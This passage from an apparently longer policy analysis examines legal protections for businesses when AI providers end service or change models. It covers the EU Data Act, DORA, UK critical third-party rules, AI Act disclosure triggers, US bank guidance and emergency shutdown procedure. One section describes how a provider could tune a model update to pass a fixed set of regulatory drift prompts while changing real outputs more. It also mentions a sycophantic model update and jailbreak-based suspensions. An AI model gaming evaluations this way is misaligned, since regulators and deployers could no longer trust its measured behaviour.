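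A customer whose provider is ending the contract might immediately give notice that it is switching, since the contract has to remain in force during the transition. The Act does not specify whether this notice stops a termination that the provider has already begun. The provider could reply that it only has to continue a contract that still exists.

The Act also has a chapter on unfair terms between businesses, so The Next Web was nearly, but not entirely, right that Cursor's users had "nothing statutory underneath" the notice they received. Under that chapter, a term is presumed unfair if it lets the party that imposed it end the contract at "unreasonably short notice" without serious grounds, taking into account whether the other party can switch and what the termination would cost it. A term is also presumed unfair if it prevents the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable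 period after termination.

These protections apply only to terms about data, such as access to it or liability for ending data-related obligations. An API contract is mainly about a service, so a court might decide that they do not cover its termination clause. They also require the customer to have tried and failed to negotiate the term. A deployer in the EU should therefore ask in writing for longer notice before accepting standard terms, even if it expects a refusal.

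### Financial firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Any outside company that supplies them with software, cloud computing or data analytics counts as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* OpenAI would count if a bank bought its API directly.

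DORA's Article 30 lists what the contract must contain, including service levels, minimum notice for termination and the return of data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period while the firm moves elsewhere or brings the work in-house. Article 28 requires the firm to document and test an exit plan for such functions.

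DORA thus gives financial firms the transition clause that other customers have to negotiate for. But it makes the bank responsible for securing the clause, and the bank may not have enough bargaining power to get a long transition from a leading provider. DORA also doesn't specify how many days are adequate. The clause could not keep a service running if a government ordered it to stop.

An organization can also depend on an AI model through a contract for another service. Suppose a bank hires a debt collector whose staff write letters with a hosted model. The bank may treat this as a debt collection contract, which falls under separate guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services. The European Banking Authority updated those guidelines in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). If nobody asks which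 software the collector uses, the bank's exit plan may leave out the model.

European Central Bank (ECB) research found that financial firms relying on the same few AI providers could share risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB advises these firms to map their dependencies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

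### Which AI providers do regulators supervise?

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They published their first list, of 19 companies, on November 18, 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that the criteria include the damage a large failure would cause and how heavily important institutions rely on the supplier.

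OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list as of December 3, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris the day before, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but set no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A supplier can also volunteer for the list, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

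The list does include Google Cloud, which sells Google's own Gemini models, as well as AWS and Microsoft, which host models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a bank uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock service, regulators oversee AWS but not Anthropic, so they would have little say if Anthropic decided to withdraw the model.

The overseers can demand information, inspect suppliers, issue recommendations and fine suppliers that refuse to cooperate. But a supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier, which puts pressure on a careless supplier but does nothing to stop one that wants to leave.

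The overseers may also have limited influence outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the overseers have over cloud providers when the list names some EU subsidiaries.

The UK's critical third parties regime puts more of the duty on the supplier. The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators oversee them under rules in force since January 2025. A designated company must report serious incidents, test its ability to withstand severe disruption and manage the risks of changing its services. It must also have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, whatever the reason, including transferring the service and returning data where applicable.

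The UK regime comes closer than DORA to protecting a customer whose supplier leaves, but it has no effect until the Treasury designates a supplier. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none in the regime's first year, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies. Business Quarter's December article says that EU and UK regulators agreed in January to cooperate on oversight, but it reports no UK designation of an AI provider.

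### What the AI Act makes providers disclose

The EU AI Act regulates AI models as well as the products built with them. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation includes the model's abilities and limits, release date, input and output formats, and integration instructions.

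Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to give such customers their latest documentation. They also promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

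In the claims example, the vendor has a right to this documentation because it builds the AI system, but the claims firm, which only uses the system, does not. Neither the article nor the transparency chapter sets a minimum notice period before a provider changes or retires a model. A provider could change a safety classifier without warning and update its documentation the next day.

The law is also unclear about which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large a change has to be. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns companies that train an existing model further. A new system prompt needs no training, so it would not reach that threshold.

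### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these terms with three tests, each with its own consequence, so that a provider would not have to repeat a full safety evaluation after every small adjustment.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | A past change it might have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation; regulators may reconsider the model's legal status | Google's redirection of a Gemini preview to a better programmer |
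| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold, or fewer follow a required format | Update the documentation | OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools, search, tokenizer or computing per answer | Record and disclose it within a fixed period | Anthropic's instruction to Claude to write less |

The last column applies the proposal to earlier cases. Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative thresholds, so it is unclear whether the first two changes would have been large enough.

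The component trigger is probably the most useful to deployers because it doesn't depend on a test result. Anthropic's instruction to write less would not have set off a trigger based on the company's own early tests. But a provider can't disclose a fault it doesn't know about, so Anthropic's routing errors in 2025 would have remained undisclosed until somebody found them.

Providers could also tune their models to the tests. Suppose regulators use 1,000 fixed prompts and set the drift threshold at 5%. A provider could adjust an update until only 1% of the answers to those prompts changed, even if the update altered 6% of the claims firm's assessments. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

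They also expect providers to object to the cost, the additional audits and the loss of flexibility. Aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules about disclosing changes, which shows that such rules can work in technical industries. But AI products, unlike aircraft, can change several times a week, and a log of every routing adjustment might be too long for anyone to read.

Outsiders would need permission to check what providers disclose. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, perhaps limited to non-commercial work whose methods are public. With that limit, the protection would help academics more than the claims firm, which tests models for its own business.

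The proposal still leaves a gap for deployers, because disclosure can come after the change. If a provider starts using a new classifier on Monday and discloses it on Friday, a firm can recheck that week's claims, but it had no chance to test the classifier first.

### Banks and government buyers in the United States

US bank supervisors also put the duty on the customer. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. They also advised banks to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible. Joint guidance from 2023 on third-party suppliers covers the end of a contract, when a bank can move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop doing it.

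The guidance influences what bank examiners ask, but it gives a bank no right to continued service. A 1962 law also lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks. It was meant to keep outsourced work as safe as work done inside the bank, and it doesn't require a supplier to continue its service.

US and European banking regulators have questioned banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and the banks' plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, citing Reuters). A bank that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as its backup may therefore have to justify that choice to its examiner.

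The US government protects itself as a buyer of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to avoid depending on one vendor. It recommended contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. These terms are for federal contracts, so a private company gets them only if it can negotiate them itself.

### Should a government have to give notice?

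After the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply a "durable, transparent process" equally to all developers of the most capable models. It argued that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on.

Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. A statute could tie the response to the score, setting a deadline to fix minor jailbreaks and requiring the provider to withdraw the model immediately for the most dangerous ones. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government should not simply adopt theirs.

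A statutory process would also allow someone to correct mistakes. The Export Control Reform Act, one of the two legal grounds for the June order, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily. The statutory process could require written reasons, an order no broader than the danger, and an expiry date.

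The security case for acting without notice is that a warning also reaches attackers. If a jailbreak does unlock dangerous abilities, attackers could use it during a week's notice period, and a public hearing might show them how. The evidence may also come from intelligence sources that the government cannot reveal.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Leaving other considerations aside, a government should order an immediate shutdown if

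probability that the danger is real × daily harm the shutdown would prevent > daily cost of the shutdown

Suppose a shutdown costs users $5 million a day and would prevent $100 million of harm a day if the danger is real. The shutdown breaks even if there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. But if attackers could do nearly the same things with other models, it might prevent only $4 million of harm a day, and it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Anthropic's tests of weaker models were therefore relevant to the decision, and a government with no procedure for hearing such evidence may overestimate what a shutdown would achieve.

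The government can also hear from the provider without warning anyone else. In June, Fable 5 stayed online for about nine hours after the government's first call, so a closed hearing that afternoon would not have lengthened the exposure.

US aviation law offers a better model for real emergencies than advance notice does. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect. If the holder challenges the emergency, the National Transportation Safety Board has five days to decide whether the order should stay in force during the appeal, and 60 days to decide the appeal. A similar rule for AI models could have produced a first independent decision well before Fable 5 returned on July 1. Customers would still have lost access without warning, but they would have known when to expect that decision.

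### What bank customers gained

Governments and courts have tried several remedies for customers whose banks close their accounts. In the UK, for contracts made since April 28, 2026, banks must give a specific explanation and 90 days' notice, up from two months. They must also tell customers how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and very small businesses. The rule has exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. It is too new to have shown much effect, and many existing customers still have older contracts.

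A 90-day notice rule for AI would have made a large difference to Windsurf, which got less than five days' notice, but little difference to Cursor, which got about two and a half months. The rule would need its own exceptions for malware, child abuse and large-scale distillation. It would not protect the claims firm unless it also required vendors to pass the notice on.

The EU took a different approach for payment companies, which need bank accounts to operate but often compete with banks. Since 2018, its second Payment Services Directive has required banks to give these companies access to accounts on objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate terms, and to explain any refusal to the national authority. Payment companies still had difficulty opening and keeping accounts, as the European Commission acknowledged when it proposed stricter rules in 2023.

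An AI version might require providers to serve vendors that compete with them on the same terms as other customers. OpenAI could then have refused Cursor only for a reason that would apply to any customer, such as evidence of distillation. The experience with banks suggests that a regulator would have to check those reasons, rather than just receive them. A provider could also say that it had no spare computing capacity, as Anthropic did in part about Windsurf, and a regulator would find this hard to disprove.

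The third remedy is a court order. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which handled a large share of remittances to Somalia. Dahabshiil argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. In November, the High Court in London granted an interim injunction that required Barclays to keep the account open until trial. They settled in April 2014, and Dahabshiil moved to other banking arrangements. The injunction gave Dahabshiil several more months, but no court decided whether Barclays had broken the law.

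Nayara did not get an interim order like Dahabshiil's in its Delhi case against Microsoft. An AI customer that wanted to follow Dahabshiil would have to show that its provider might be dominant. EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50%. Menlo Ventures' latest estimate of enterprise API spending would put Anthropic above that share, but the estimate is based on a survey of US buyers. The customer would also have to be able to afford lawyers. An ombudsman would be more useful to most small deployers, provided that it decided within days rather than the 90 days that the Data Act gives its bodies for settling disputes about switching.

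Any of these duties could also make providers more reluctant to accept customers. If a provider has to serve a suspicious customer for another 90 days and remains liable for what the customer does, it has a reason to reject doubtful applicants. Small and foreign companies would probably suffer most, as they did with the banks.

de Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, explain why banks go beyond what the law requires. They draw on a study of South African banks, many of which did not use the simpler identity checks that the law allowed for basic accounts. When a rule was unclear, compliance officers tended to design procedures that would satisfy every interpretation a regulator or court might adopt. Some also prepared for stricter rules that they expected later, or found it easier to treat all customers alike. The chapter concludes that regulators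 who want fewer account closures should avoid strengthening such pressures.

A notice rule for AI would therefore need to protect the provider too. The law could exempt a provider from liability for a customer's conduct during the notice period if the provider limits and monitors the customer's usage and reports anything suspicious. Sanctions law would need a matching change, such as an automatic wind-down period for software services. Otherwise a provider in Microsoft's position would have to choose between breaking the notice rule and risking a sanctions penalty, and it would probably cut the customer off.
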